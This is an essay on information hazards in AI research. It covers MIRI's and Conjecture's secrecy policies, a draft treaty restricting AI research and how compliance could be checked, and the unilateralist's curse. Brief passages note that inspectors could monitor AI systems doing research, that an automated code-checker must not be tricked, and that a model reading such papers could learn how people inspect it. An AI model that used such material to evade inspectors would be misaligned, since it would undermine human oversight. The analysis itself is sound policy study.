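Some evidence suggests that this could work. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. It improved after some members of Bloomfield's team trained it further on such viruses. Leaving data out therefore limits a model, but anyone who has both the model and the data can undo the limit, which is a reason to control the data as well as the training. Controlling the data matters more for models like Evo 2 than for chatbots because, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out, they cannot assess a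 user's intent or refuse a request.

Bloomfield and colleagues based the levels on their expectation that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous than its genetic sequence alone, but they say this still needs testing. Some models already predict viral fitness from sequences, and if that approach generalises, the team would have to redraw the levels. Jassi Pannu, one of the team, told Axios in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky, so some developers guess which viral data to exclude.

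*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the worry that restricting access to pathogen data could slow the response to an outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak. But someone has to recognise the outbreak first, and quick sharing may help most in the earliest days.

### Seven points of comparison

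The entries in the table are judgements about typical cases.

| | Nuclear weapons | Dangerous biology | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical bottleneck | Fissile material, which takes large plants to produce | Laboratory skill, equipment and samples | Compute, mainly for large training runs |
| Breadth of use | Narrow: weapons, power and some science | Broad: medicine, farming and public health | Very broad: most work that people do on computers |
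| Who does the research | Mainly governments and their contractors | Universities, public institutes and companies | Mainly companies at the frontier; many others on a small scale |
| Speed of progress | Slow: facilities take years to build | Moderate: experiments on living things take time | Fast: a small experiment may take minutes |
| Does harm need intent? | Usually, apart from accidents | No: a virus can escape from a laboratory | No: honest developers can cause it by moving too fast |
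| Can defences ship quickly? | No | Rarely: vaccines and drugs need testing | Often for software and hosted models, but not for downloaded weights |
| Can anyone list dangerous findings in advance? | Largely | Partly | Only for some misuse, and hardly at all for acceleration |

The difference in speed comes mostly from testing. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) predicts that AI will speed up fields that can check results on a computer more than fields that need laboratories, patients or particle colliders. Much AI research can be checked on a computer, although some of it requires large, expensive training runs.

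The last row matters most for information hazards, because busy officials need a list to apply a rule. A list of dangerous AI findings written in 2017 would probably not have included the transformer.

### Where the analogy holds

In all three fields, a demonstration can be hazardous even without the details. The French estimate of 1939 contained no bomb design, but it persuaded scientists in two countries that the subject deserved their governments' attention. The redacted flu papers would still have revealed that H5N1 could spread between mammals. OpenAI's o1 announcement showed rivals that a general approach worked. The demonstration may also be the part that defenders need, which is why, in the flu case, the board wanted to publish it even when it was most worried.

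Publication is also permanent in all three fields, whereas an author who withholds something can still release it later. That is a good reason to start with limited access when the hazard is uncertain. The botulinum case shows the drawbacks of limiting access without setting a date to review the decision.

### Where the analogy breaks down

A method for separating uranium isotopes has few uses, so most people lose nothing if it stays secret. A cheaper way to train models would help hospitals, translators and safety researchers as well as reckless developers. Secrecy about AI therefore deprives the public of more benefits, and it is harder to write a rule that targets only the harmful uses.

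The incentives also differ. Szilard had to ask academics to give up the publications on which their careers depended, and at one point he suggested paying younger physicists to make up for it. AI companies already pay their staff to keep secrets, so it is easy to get a company to stay silent but harder to get it to share what it knows about safety. Governments also can't rely on attaching conditions to research grants, as they did in biology, because a company that doesn't need a grant can ignore its conditions.

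The third difference, which has no good precedent, is that an AI model can do research, as the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis showed. Companies already use such models to develop their successors. A virus can evolve, but neither a virus nor a bomb can do research. A laboratory that releases a capable model may therefore also be releasing the model's future findings, which nobody has reviewed. Neither a list of known hazards nor a committee that reads papers can cover these findings.

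### Counting chips

AI looks easier to govern than biology in one respect. Someone with a sample of a virus can grow more, but advanced chips have to be manufactured, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that only a handful of companies make them. Those companies see the designs of the chips they make, so a government could learn how many exist and track where they go. Frontier training runs use more than 100,000 chips, and that many are hard to hide.

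Chips matter for research as well as for products, because testing whether a method works at the frontier eventually requires a lot of compute. Inspectors could focus on sites with that much compute, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. If AI systems come to do most of the research, inspectors could also monitor them far more closely than would be acceptable with human scientists.

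### Research too small to detect

The opposing argument is that AI research can be hard to detect. Clusters of eight chips were enough for about half of the innovations Barnett studied, and no known method could reliably find every cluster that small. Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants, but chips and data centres are the only part of AI research with a notable physical footprint, and a secret project may need few of them. Copies of an AI that does research would be even harder to find than human researchers, particularly if the model were small enough to run on a home computer.

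Chips also have harmless uses, so knowing where 10,000 of them are does not reveal whether they are running a translation service or testing a new training method.

Better algorithms also weaken any limit based on chips. Suppose a training run needs 100,000 chips today, and the compute needed for the same result falls sixfold a year, as in the central estimate by Ho and colleagues. After two years, a developer could match that run in the same time with about 2,800 chips. This is why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty combines limits on chips with restrictions on research.

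Counting chips controls large training runs much better than it controls findings. It could stop a small group from building a frontier model this year, but not from discovering a way to train models with half as many chips or posting that method online. If the group posted it, governments would have to halve their limit on chips to keep the same restriction on what developers can build.

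## Secrecy norms in the rationalist and AI safety communities

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) stopped publishing most of its research in 2018, and in 2025 some of its staff drafted a treaty that would make certain AI research illegal. Atomic secrecy moved in a similar direction, from a request among physicists to law.

MIRI belongs to two overlapping communities. The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, the blog Yudkowsky founded. Its members share an interest in clear reasoning, decision theory and the future of AI, and many live in or near Berkeley, California. The AI safety community is broader and includes researchers at universities, nonprofits and AI companies, some of whom have no connection with LessWrong.

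People in these communities tend to worry more about acceleration than about misuse. Many think the worst outcome would be a superintelligent AI that nobody can control, and well-meaning developers could build one by mistake. Safety research is also hard to separate from research that makes AI more capable. Conjecture expected its employees to come across ways of improving AI systems while working on alignment.

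### MIRI's policy of 2018

In November 2018, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2018), announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most of the institute's research would become "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected safety benefit. Most scientists, by contrast, publish unless they have a reason not to.

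MIRI was looking for an alternative to the usual way of training AI, one that would make a system's goals easier to understand and control. Soares called the work "deconfusion", meaning learning to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". At ten, he could not see how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, but by 20 he had learned concepts that resolved the puzzle. He thought researchers were still similarly confused about what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal.

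He gave five reasons for the policy:

1. MIRI was in a hurry to reduce the risk of human extinction.
2. Half-formed ideas would be of little use to most outsiders.
3. Researchers would make faster progress if they did not have to write explanations or justify their intuitions to a wide audience.
4. The research might help other people build more capable AI, and researchers thought more freely when they did not have to worry about this.
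5. Even if such a worry turned out to be silly, researchers could share an idea with colleagues first and assess its danger later, before any wider release.

Only the last two reasons concern danger. The others would favour publishing less even if the research were safe. To illustrate the second reason, Soares compared MIRI's notes to those of the physicist Michael Faraday, who recorded what he knew about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of observations and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed this knowledge into a few equations, and most scientists could wait for those.

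Soares could not tell in advance whether MIRI's research would make AI more capable, and he used two examples from mathematics to explain why. Computers usually round the results of their calculations, which introduces small errors. Interval arithmetic, one of his examples, instead keeps a lower and an upper limit for each number. If a number lies between 4 and 9, for example, its square root lies between 2 and 3. This shows the user how large the error could be but does not speed up the calculation. If MIRI's insights were like interval arithmetic, it should spread them as widely as possible.

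Probability theory is a less reassuring example. It isn't enough on its own to sort photographs of cats, and a programmer can build a program that sorts them without thinking much about probability theory, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. If MIRI's insights were similar, publishing them might lead to more capable AI years later. Soares therefore favoured caution and possibly very long delays before publication. He acknowledged that the danger would be smaller if powerful AI was only a few years away, because other researchers would have little time to build on MIRI's ideas, but he did not want a policy that was safe only in that case.

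He also reported that he and MIRI's other researchers shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet worked out. They said their discussions ranged more widely in closed meetings, where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room. This is plausible, but it rests on the researchers' accounts of their own thinking. The meetings may also have gone well for other reasons. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) noted that small research retreats tend to produce unusually good conversations, and attributed much of this to the retreats' novelty and short duration.

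Soares conceded in advance that the policy would have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and judge new researchers, and harder to raise money from donors who could see less of its work. It would get less feedback from researchers elsewhere, who would also learn less from MIRI. Keeping secrets would take effort and cause social friction. He planned to address the recruitment problem and was not very worried about outsiders learning less, but he expected MIRI to face the other drawbacks in full. He still thought MIRI would make faster progress overall.

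### What happened to the research

Two years later, Soares wrote that the secret project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He suggested that MIRI had carried out the project badly, that the problem was too hard, or that the underlying theory was wrong. He did not mention secrecy, although outside critics might have caught a mistake in the theory or its execution.

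The failure is weak evidence against the policy, because MIRI was attempting something very difficult and nobody knows how an open version would have done. Most of the work remains unpublished, so outsiders can't investigate which of the three causes was to blame. The policy's benefits are just as hard to see, because secrecy prevented harm only if the research contained something an AI company could use, and outsiders can't tell whether it did.

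MIRI still published some theoretical work in 2020, including a new mathematical framework for describing agents, but warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

The predicted funding trouble does not seem to have been serious. MIRI listed about $6.4 million in support for 2020, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, and MIRI (2024) reported that it had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019. A large funder can ask for a private explanation of secret work, which would be impractical for hundreds of small donors. A less well-connected organisation might therefore have more difficulty raising money.

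### Conjecture's three labels

MIRI set a default for its results. Conjecture's policy of 2022 instead puts each project under one of three labels.

| Label | Who may know | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Specific individuals | A written list names everyone who knows, including the company's infohazard coordinator |
| Private | Specific groups, such as Conjecture and one other research organisation | Members may discuss it within those groups but not publish it or post it online |
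| Public | Anyone | Employees still use discretion about whom they tell |

Conjecture labels projects rather than single ideas because people can keep track of one secret more easily than 100. This hides more than necessary, since everything about a secret project is secret unless its members agree in writing to an exception. The company prefers to make projects either secret or public, but it added a label between the two because it did not have time to record every conversation with outside researchers.

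Because publication is permanent, the rules make secrecy easier than release. A technical project that could conceivably make AI more capable starts out secret. Anyone can ask for secrecy, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. A private project can become public only if every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree.

Requiring every member of a project to agree before releasing results may keep harmless work hidden. If five members judge independently, and each has a 90% chance of recognising that the results are harmless, the chance that all five agree to a release is only 59%.

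Under Conjecture's policy, employees should not volunteer that they are keeping a secret, but if someone asks, they should admit that the policy prevents them from answering. Anyone who intentionally leaks a secret, including the company's leaders, loses their job. Conjecture promised leniency for honest mistakes because it wanted people to report them.

### The case for keeping nearly everything private

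In 2024 a LessWrong contributor argued for a much stricter norm, under which alignment researchers would discuss nearly all their ideas about AI only in private with people they trust. On this view, almost any insight into AI is a potential exfohazard.

The argument depends on whether a paper speeds up alignment research more than it speeds up the development of dangerous AI. Suppose alignment research needs another 12 years and dangerous AI will arrive in ten. A paper that saves both fields a month still leaves alignment two years late. A paper that saves alignment researchers one month and AI companies two adds a month to that delay, even though it is a real contribution to safety.

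Supporters of strict secrecy think that few papers do more good than harm. They argue that far more people work on making AI capable than on making it safe, and that these people have more money to exploit what they read. A method for understanding or steering a model is useful to any developer, including a reckless one. Even small harms matter, because they add up when many researchers face the same choice about whether to publish. Repeating an idea that is already public can also be an attention hazard, meaning that it increases risk by drawing attention to the idea.

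This norm would also slow down alignment research, as its defender conceded. No good system existed for sharing ideas privately, so researchers would have to keep most of them to themselves for the time being. That would be a serious loss if the comparison between the fields is wrong, as other researchers who replied thought it was. They argued that ideas that make AI much more capable are very hard to come up with. In their view, AI companies already have more ideas than they can test and don't know which ones work.

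The reply fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that two innovations accounted for most of the efficiency gained, although researchers who write such a rare paper may not recognise its importance. The strict norm rests on a guess about the most important quantity, how much the average alignment paper helps either field, because nobody has measured it.

### How secrecy can protect weak ideas

The most thorough criticism of these norms came in 2023 from an alignment researcher who had once supported them. He accepted that some findings are too dangerous to publish, but concluded that researchers were treating far too many findings this way.

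The critic's main objection to secrecy is that it prevents feedback. Most clever ideas in machine learning fail when someone tries them. If one in 50 works, a researcher who keeps 50 ideas secret because he thinks they are too dangerous to discuss may believe for years that he has 50 breakthroughs, when testing them would have shown that 49 were wrong. He may not check whether someone else has published them, because he doesn't intend to use them. The critic recalled hearing about supposedly dangerous ideas that turned out to have been in the published literature for years, with mixed results.

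An apparent gap in the literature can be misleading too. Researchers rarely publish failures, so several students may have already tried and abandoned an idea that looks new.

The critic's examples are anonymous and he did not say how many there were, but the mechanism is believable. The botulinum false alarm of 2013 is a documented example from biology.

Secrecy can also confer status. Someone who claims to have a dangerous idea appears both brilliant and responsible, and nobody can show that the idea is worthless without seeing it. Inside an organisation, access to secrets can become a sign of rank. Conjecture foresaw this and told its staff that access was not a mark of status, since a junior engineer might know things that a senior one did not, but employees may not have seen it that way.

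The most serious criticism of secrecy is that people can use it to exercise power over others. A leader can justify a decision by saying the reasons are too dangerous to share, or use secrecy to keep employees from telling each other about bad treatment. Unlike the other problems with secrecy, this one requires bad faith.

The critic also thought the norms rest on a mistaken picture of science, in which a few trusted geniuses solve the problem among themselves. Progress in machine learning has come from thousands of people building on each other's work. If the advances of 2012 had been known only to the experts of that year, most of the people who later improved the field could not have joined it. A trusted group that reviews secret ideas would not solve this, because it would soon have too many to review and would miss contributions from people nobody had heard of yet.

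He proposed that people call a finding hazardous only if it meets four conditions:

1. Strong evidence shows that it makes AI substantially more capable, by more than a typical paper at a leading conference.
2. It works in real systems at a large scale.
3. The field does not already know about it.
4. It has no particular benefit for safety.

These conditions would eliminate most exaggerated claims, but the second is very demanding. Suppose the team with the half-price training method has tested it only on small models. The method does not yet meet the condition, so the team could publish it, and a large company could then find out that it works at scale. By that time it would be too late to withhold it. The conditions work better as a test of whether to keep a finding secret permanently than of whether to wait a few weeks while someone checks it. (The critic made an exception for a new technique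 that sped up training a hundredfold, which he thought people should generally not share.)

### How secrecy affects the people who keep it

Jessica Taylor (2021) described the personal side of MIRI's secrecy in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, runs workshops on reasoning and has close ties to MIRI. Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, so her account covers an earlier, less formal stage of its secrecy.

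She recalls that researchers were told not to ask each other what they were working on, because a colleague with a secret project would then have to reveal that it existed. They could tell an executive about their work, and he would put people with similar projects in touch. Some readers of her account thought this secrecy made little sense in a group whose members already understood the danger, while others pointed out that many ordinary organisations keep secrets from their own staff.

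Taylor also recalls people discouraging her from writing a blog post about when human-level AI would arrive, on the grounds that open discussion might bring it sooner. MIRI later published such estimates from its own researchers.

In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic episode and went into hospital. She blames several things, including an environment that encouraged her to believe a careless blog post could help destroy the world, and where she could not talk freely about that belief. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that she had left out important context. He put most of the blame on psychedelic drugs and on a circle of MIRI's critics she was close to. Readers voted strongly in favour of his comment over her post.

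Taylor disputed this in a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021). She wrote that she had noticed problems at MIRI before she talked to its critics, and that talking to them had been a relief. Neither website votes nor conflicting recollections can establish what caused the illness.

Taylor's argument about information does not depend on the cause of her illness. She argues that MIRI asked employees and donors to accept extraordinary claims about the importance of its work, but kept secret the evidence they needed to judge those claims and much of the evidence that the secrecy was necessary. They therefore had to trust the leaders' judgement. Taylor contrasts this with mathematicians of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, who kept their methods secret but proved they had them by winning public problem-solving contests.

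As an example, she recalls Soares telling her that the pieces needed to build human-level AI were probably already available, and encouraging her to work out how to combine them. She concluded that he was hinting at secret knowledge. According to a note she added later, Soares replied that he had not meant to say the pieces were likely to be available already.

Conjecture favours secrecy but acknowledged that it can be hard on people. Many of its employees were young immigrants who socialised mainly with colleagues and mostly talked about work. The company considered ensuring that nobody worked only on secret projects, and letting a trusted friend know the outline of a project so that its members had someone to talk to. Its concern was partly practical, because a stressed or isolated employee is more likely to leak secrets. It also thought that some of the strain was appropriate and that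 it should generally avoid hiring people who found it hard to keep secrets.

Most of the evidence for and against these norms is testimony. Soares said that closed meetings helped people think, the 2023 critic described what he had seen, and Taylor described her experience four years after the fact. The written policies are firmer evidence, but they show what organisations intended rather than what happened. Nobody has compared similar research groups with and without such rules, or counted how many withheld ideas later proved important.

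### From a private norm to a proposed law

In early 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, but they had found that the public and politicians took warnings about extinction more seriously than expected. By the end of the year, MIRI was recruiting communications specialists and researchers in technical governance, the study of how governments could enforce rules on AI.

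In November 2025, MIRI's governance team published its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Member countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²².

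Better algorithms would weaken these limits, just as they weaken limits on chips. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations to train today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could train it without any monitoring. A single breakthrough, or a different approach to AI that needs much less compute, could shorten that time.

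Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to train;
- ways to train AI across many scattered computers, or otherwise to avoid the treaty's limits;
- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. An international office would classify restricted research as either controlled, meaning governments monitor it, or banned. Member countries could not fund, teach or publish banned research, and would have to stop anyone within their borders from doing it.

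The half-price training method offers a big saving, but the draft does not define "dramatically", so it is unclear how the office would treat the method. The office would interpret the categories and could change them as the field developed. This flexibility makes sense in a fast-moving field, but it makes it harder for researchers to know in advance what is legal.

Article VIII goes much further than the policies of MIRI and Conjecture, which applied only to people who had chosen to work there and could leave. The treaty would apply to everyone in its member countries. It would also prohibit the research itself, whereas MIRI's researchers could continue any project they kept secret. Someone else could still discover and publish a harmless idea that MIRI had wrongly withheld, but nobody in a member country could legally work on one that the treaty's office had wrongly banned.

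Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but consider it unavoidable here. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the draft describes a gradual path towards it. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then share information about their most powerful systems, and only later negotiate binding limits.

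### Checking compliance

Under Article IX, each country would set penalties severe enough to deter banned research and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. Officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The draft also suggests incentives, like the centre that several countries set up in 1994 to give Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills.

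*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, by Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the treaty, lists 28 possible enforcement measures. Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the best ways to find secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial wrongdoing 10% to 30% of the money it collects as a result, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar scheme could reward people who report illegal AI research.

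Scher favours automatic checks for known companies. An AI system could read a company's code and report to inspectors only whether it contained banned research, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would have to make sure the company submitted all its code and that nobody could trick the system.

Small experiments are harder to police. The treaty would require countries to monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, but many innovations need less computing power than that, so someone could discover a new method on unmonitored chips. But they would probably need a monitored data centre to train a large model with it, and inspectors there could notice that the method was new. This check fails if a government has a secret data centre, which Scher considers the most difficult problem. The problem would become more serious if AI systems learned to do most of the research,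 because a secret project would then need chips but few human experts who might talk.

Scher expects that outlawing the research would cut the effort spent on it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, mainly because most people and companies obey the law. He calls this estimate speculative and is unsure how easily countries could verify a ban.

He also warns that governments could misuse some of these measures to suppress legitimate research or persecute political opponents. Whistleblower schemes carry little risk of this, but the measures also include lie detectors, sting operations and software that records what researchers do on their work computers.

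## Where the categories give unclear guidance

Suppose researchers at an AI company develop a new interpretability method, a way of working out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. When the model makes a mistake, the method traces the mistake to particular calculations, and then to the training examples that led the model to make them. The researchers notice that the method also identifies examples from which the model learns nothing new. Leaving those out cuts the cost of training by a third.

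This result is invented, but something like it is plausible. *Intentional design*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes using such tools to predict what a model will learn from a given example, then intervening to change what it learns. Interpretability can also require extra compute. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) found that building it into a model from the start carried a small penalty, which did not grow with scale.

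Publishing the invented method would help safety researchers find out why models fail, and it would also help every developer train models more cheaply. The table covers the method under each of Bostrom's main categories.

| Category | How the method could do harm | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Other developers run the code and cut their costs immediately | Strong |
| Idea | An expert may need only the principle of dropping examples that teach nothing | Strong |
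| Attention | Developers search old interpretability papers for more savings | Strong |
| Template | Rivals copy the way the team works | Weak |
| Signaling | Rivals learn how cheaply the company can train | Strong |
| Evocation | A vivid account of one failure makes readers think they understand the whole model | Weak |
| Adversarial risks | A competitor or hostile government gets a better model for the same money | Strong |
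| Social organisation and markets | If only the company can explain failures, customers cannot tell which models are reliable | Moderate |
| Irrationality and error | Engineers trust a neat explanation that covers only part of a failure | Moderate |
| Valuable states and activities | Developers tune models to look good under the method, which spoils it as a test | Moderate |
| Information technology systems | A later model reads the paper and learns how people inspect it | Weak |
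| Development | The whole industry builds more capable models sooner | Strong |

Six of the twelve categories fit the method well, and Bostrom gives no rule for choosing between them. The choice matters because the categories call for different responses. Secrecy reduces the development hazard but creates the market hazard. A manager can therefore classify the method correctly and still argue either for publishing it, by stressing the customers, or for withholding it, by stressing the industry.

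### What the labels leave out

The categories don't distinguish large hazards from small ones. A technique that cuts training costs by a third and one that cuts them by 1% are both development hazards, but at the central rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, the first is worth about 2.7 months of progress and the second two days.

Whether information is hazardous also depends on whose interests count, and in AI research these may include the interests of the models. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, see little reason to think any existing system is conscious, but note that several prominent theorists consider conscious AI feasible. Such systems might be able to suffer, and they would be easy to copy, so a paper explaining how to build one could harm a very large number of them. A reader who thinks no computer program can have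 interests would not count this as a harm to the systems. That disagreement is about ethics and the nature of consciousness, and it arises before any question of how the information spreads.

Harmless findings can combine into a harmful one. Bostrom points out that bioweapons engineers would draw on virology, medicine and genetics, and that AI researchers may benefit from neuroscience and semiconductor physics.

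Interpretability has already produced a mild example. Researchers studying transformers discovered induction heads, components that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. Potts (2025) credits this discovery, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, with leading to better state space models, a different architecture that carries a running summary of the text. The discovery explained an existing design and became a capability gain only when other people applied it to a different one. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* concluded that the resulting models would probably not speed up AI much, but gave the downsides of publishing interpretability research more weight because of them.

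Reviewers who read papers one at a time will miss such combinations. A hundred papers form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and the paper that completes a combination may not have been written yet.

Reviewers also cannot foresee what a finding will make possible years later. Potts lists fields that people once dismissed as irrelevant, including number theory before modern encryption and neural networks until fairly recently. Someone who reviewed a neural network paper when most researchers considered the subject a dead end could reasonably have seen no hazard in it. The interpretability method's inventors can see the one-third saving, but the method's most important use in ten years may be something else.

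### The unilateralist's curse

The categories also describe a finding as if one person were deciding what to do with it. Suppose instead that ten groups have each discovered the interpretability method, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. All ten want what is best for everyone, but each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging publication safe. Only one group has to publish for the method to become public. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%.

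*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem after the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win it and pay too much. Similarly, when anyone can act alone, the most optimistic person decides for everybody. Many people could have released rabbits in Australia in the 1850s, but one person was enough to start a plague of them: Thomas Austin, who thought a few "could do little harm".

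In their model, an initiative has a true value V, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each of N agents estimates V with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If F(x) is the probability that the error is below x, the chance that at least one agent goes ahead with a harmful initiative is

P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1. A single agent then has a 16% chance of going ahead, but with five agents the chance that at least one does is 58%. No agent in the model is selfish, and each is as likely to underestimate V as to overestimate it.

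### When groups make the same mistakes

The 65% figure assumes that the ten groups err independently. Real groups read the same papers and may share blind spots. If all ten always reach the same judgement, the chance of a wrong release falls to 10%, the same as for a single group.

Between these extremes, the answer depends on how strongly the judgements are correlated. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a model in which each judge i has a score

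Zᵢ = √ρ · W + √(1 − ρ) · εᵢ.

W is a random component that all the judges share, εᵢ is judge i's own random component, and ρ is the correlation between any two judges' scores. Suppose each of the ten groups wrongly approves publication when its score falls in the lowest 10%. The table shows the chance that the harmful method is published under three rules.

| Rule for publishing | Independent judgements | Correlation of 0.6 | Identical judgements |
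|---|---|---|---|
| Any one group may publish | 65% | 36% | 10% |
| At least six of the ten must approve | 0.015% | 5% | 10% |
| All ten must approve | 1 in 10 billion | 0.4% | 10% |

When experts' judgments are correlated, the unilateralist's curse is milder, but voting also protects much less against it, so a committee of ten like-minded experts offers far less safety than its size suggests.

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for at least some judges. Li and Hai had 28 language models approve or reject items such as factual claims and computer programs. Among the openly available models, those from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6, while repeated answers from one model were nearly identical. The figure may not apply to decisions about publication, which the study did not test. But if the ten groups ask AI models for advice, their mistakes may become more alike.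 *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) warns that people who consult the same three to five models may be little more diverse as a group than the models are.

### Remedies and the problem of the veto

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" and describe three ways to follow it. Under this principle, people who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias towards action.

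The most obvious remedy is for the groups to share their evidence and reasoning until they agree. But they may not know about each other, and they may disagree about whether to share the information.

Each group could instead correct its own estimate. Its decision matters only if the other nine stay silent, so it should consider what their silence would imply. In one example, Bostrom and colleagues assume that the true values of initiatives average zero, and that both these values and the errors in estimating them have a standard deviation of 1. An agent should then act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two agents, and above 1 when there are four.

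*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people often overlook this remedy and wrongly treat the curse as inevitable. It adds that if every group stays silent because the others' silence suggests danger, their silence no longer reveals what they think. In the paper's model, the groups therefore do best if each publishes only some of the time when it thinks publication is good. With 15 groups that are each right 75% of the time, a group with a favourable impression should publish with a probability of about 15%.

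A harmful finding then comes out 43% of the time, compared with 99% if each group follows its own impression. But a beneficial one stays secret 18% of the time. If the 15 groups took a majority vote, they would make either mistake less than 2% of the time, provided their errors were independent.

The third remedy is for each group to keep its opinion but let someone else decide, or "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person decide, cuts the chance of a wrong release in the ten-group example from 65% to 10%. More sensibly, the groups could defer to a law or an existing institution, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. In 1974, for example, American microbiologists jointly paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference the next year could agree on guidelines.

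Letting only the groups that hold the interpretability method vote would exclude any laboratory that stopped looking for cheaper training because it thought the work was dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues recognise that this could skew the result, and that there is also a case for including everyone the decision affects.

Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. Suppose releasing the method would do more good than harm, and each of ten reviewers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting. The chance that at least one blocks it is again 65%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as another form of the unilateralist's curse, and give the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example. Conjecture's rule has this weakness because it requires every member of a project to agree before release.

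*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted alone have usually done the world good, and that society already punishes dissent heavily. It argues that anyone who opposes an action should point to a specific harm instead of invoking the curse. Bostrom and colleagues concede part of this, acknowledging that their principle seems to imply Daniel Ellsberg should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, because most people with access presumably opposed a leak. But they reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the pressure to conform is probably much weaker in modern science than it once was.

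Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often manage the problem. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, since later trials exist to catch such dangers. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI combines all three. This seems right for the interpretability method, because nothing like a drug trial would come between publication and use.

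### Doubts about withholding

Bostrom thinks that society may invest too little in finding and sharing information, even after accounting for every hazard, and that ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge. If the company withholds the interpretability method, other developers will keep selling models whose failures they cannot explain.

He also argues that partial information is sometimes dangerous, and that the best response may be to provide more. Suppose the company uses its method on 40 failures, explains ten of them and publishes only those ten. Customers will think it understands its models better than it does. Publishing the other 30 would correct that impression. A cautious compromise can also backfire. If the company announced the cost saving but withheld the method, rivals would look for cheaper training and safety researchers would gain nothing.

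Bostrom adds that restrictions on information have often served special interests, such as the insiders Kantrowitz described, who owed much of their power to secrets. The company has a similar interest in keeping its method secret, because the method saves $100 million on a $300 million training run.

Nonlinear, an organisation that helps start projects concerned with humanity's long-term future, summarises an essay that makes a related case. The gains from secrecy are easy to see, while the costs build up slowly, for example as insiders settle disputes by politics. An open organisation that suddenly becomes secretive keeps its good habits for a while, so secrecy may work best as a rare, short-term measure. One of the summary's commenters asked why private companies, which routinely develop products in secret, do not fail in the same way. Another suggested that profit gives them a test of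 success that government projects lack. A company's safety research has no such test either, which makes the essay's worry more relevant to the explanations of failures than to the cheaper training. (Secrecy can also isolate the staff who keep it.)

### Four ways to decide

Several tests could supply what the categories lack. They give different answers for the interpretability method.

| Test | Answer for the method | What it favours |
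|---|---|---|
| How much uplift does it give? | Almost none to petty criminals, a lot to large developers | Publishing if the worry is misuse, withholding if it is acceleration |
| Who gains? | Everyone who trains or studies models gains from publication; mainly the company gains from secrecy | Publishing |
| Can anyone undo the decision? | The company can end secrecy later but cannot take back a paper | Withholding for now |
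| Can named reviewers justify a restriction in writing? | Only if they count faster progress as a threat | Publishing, or limited access |

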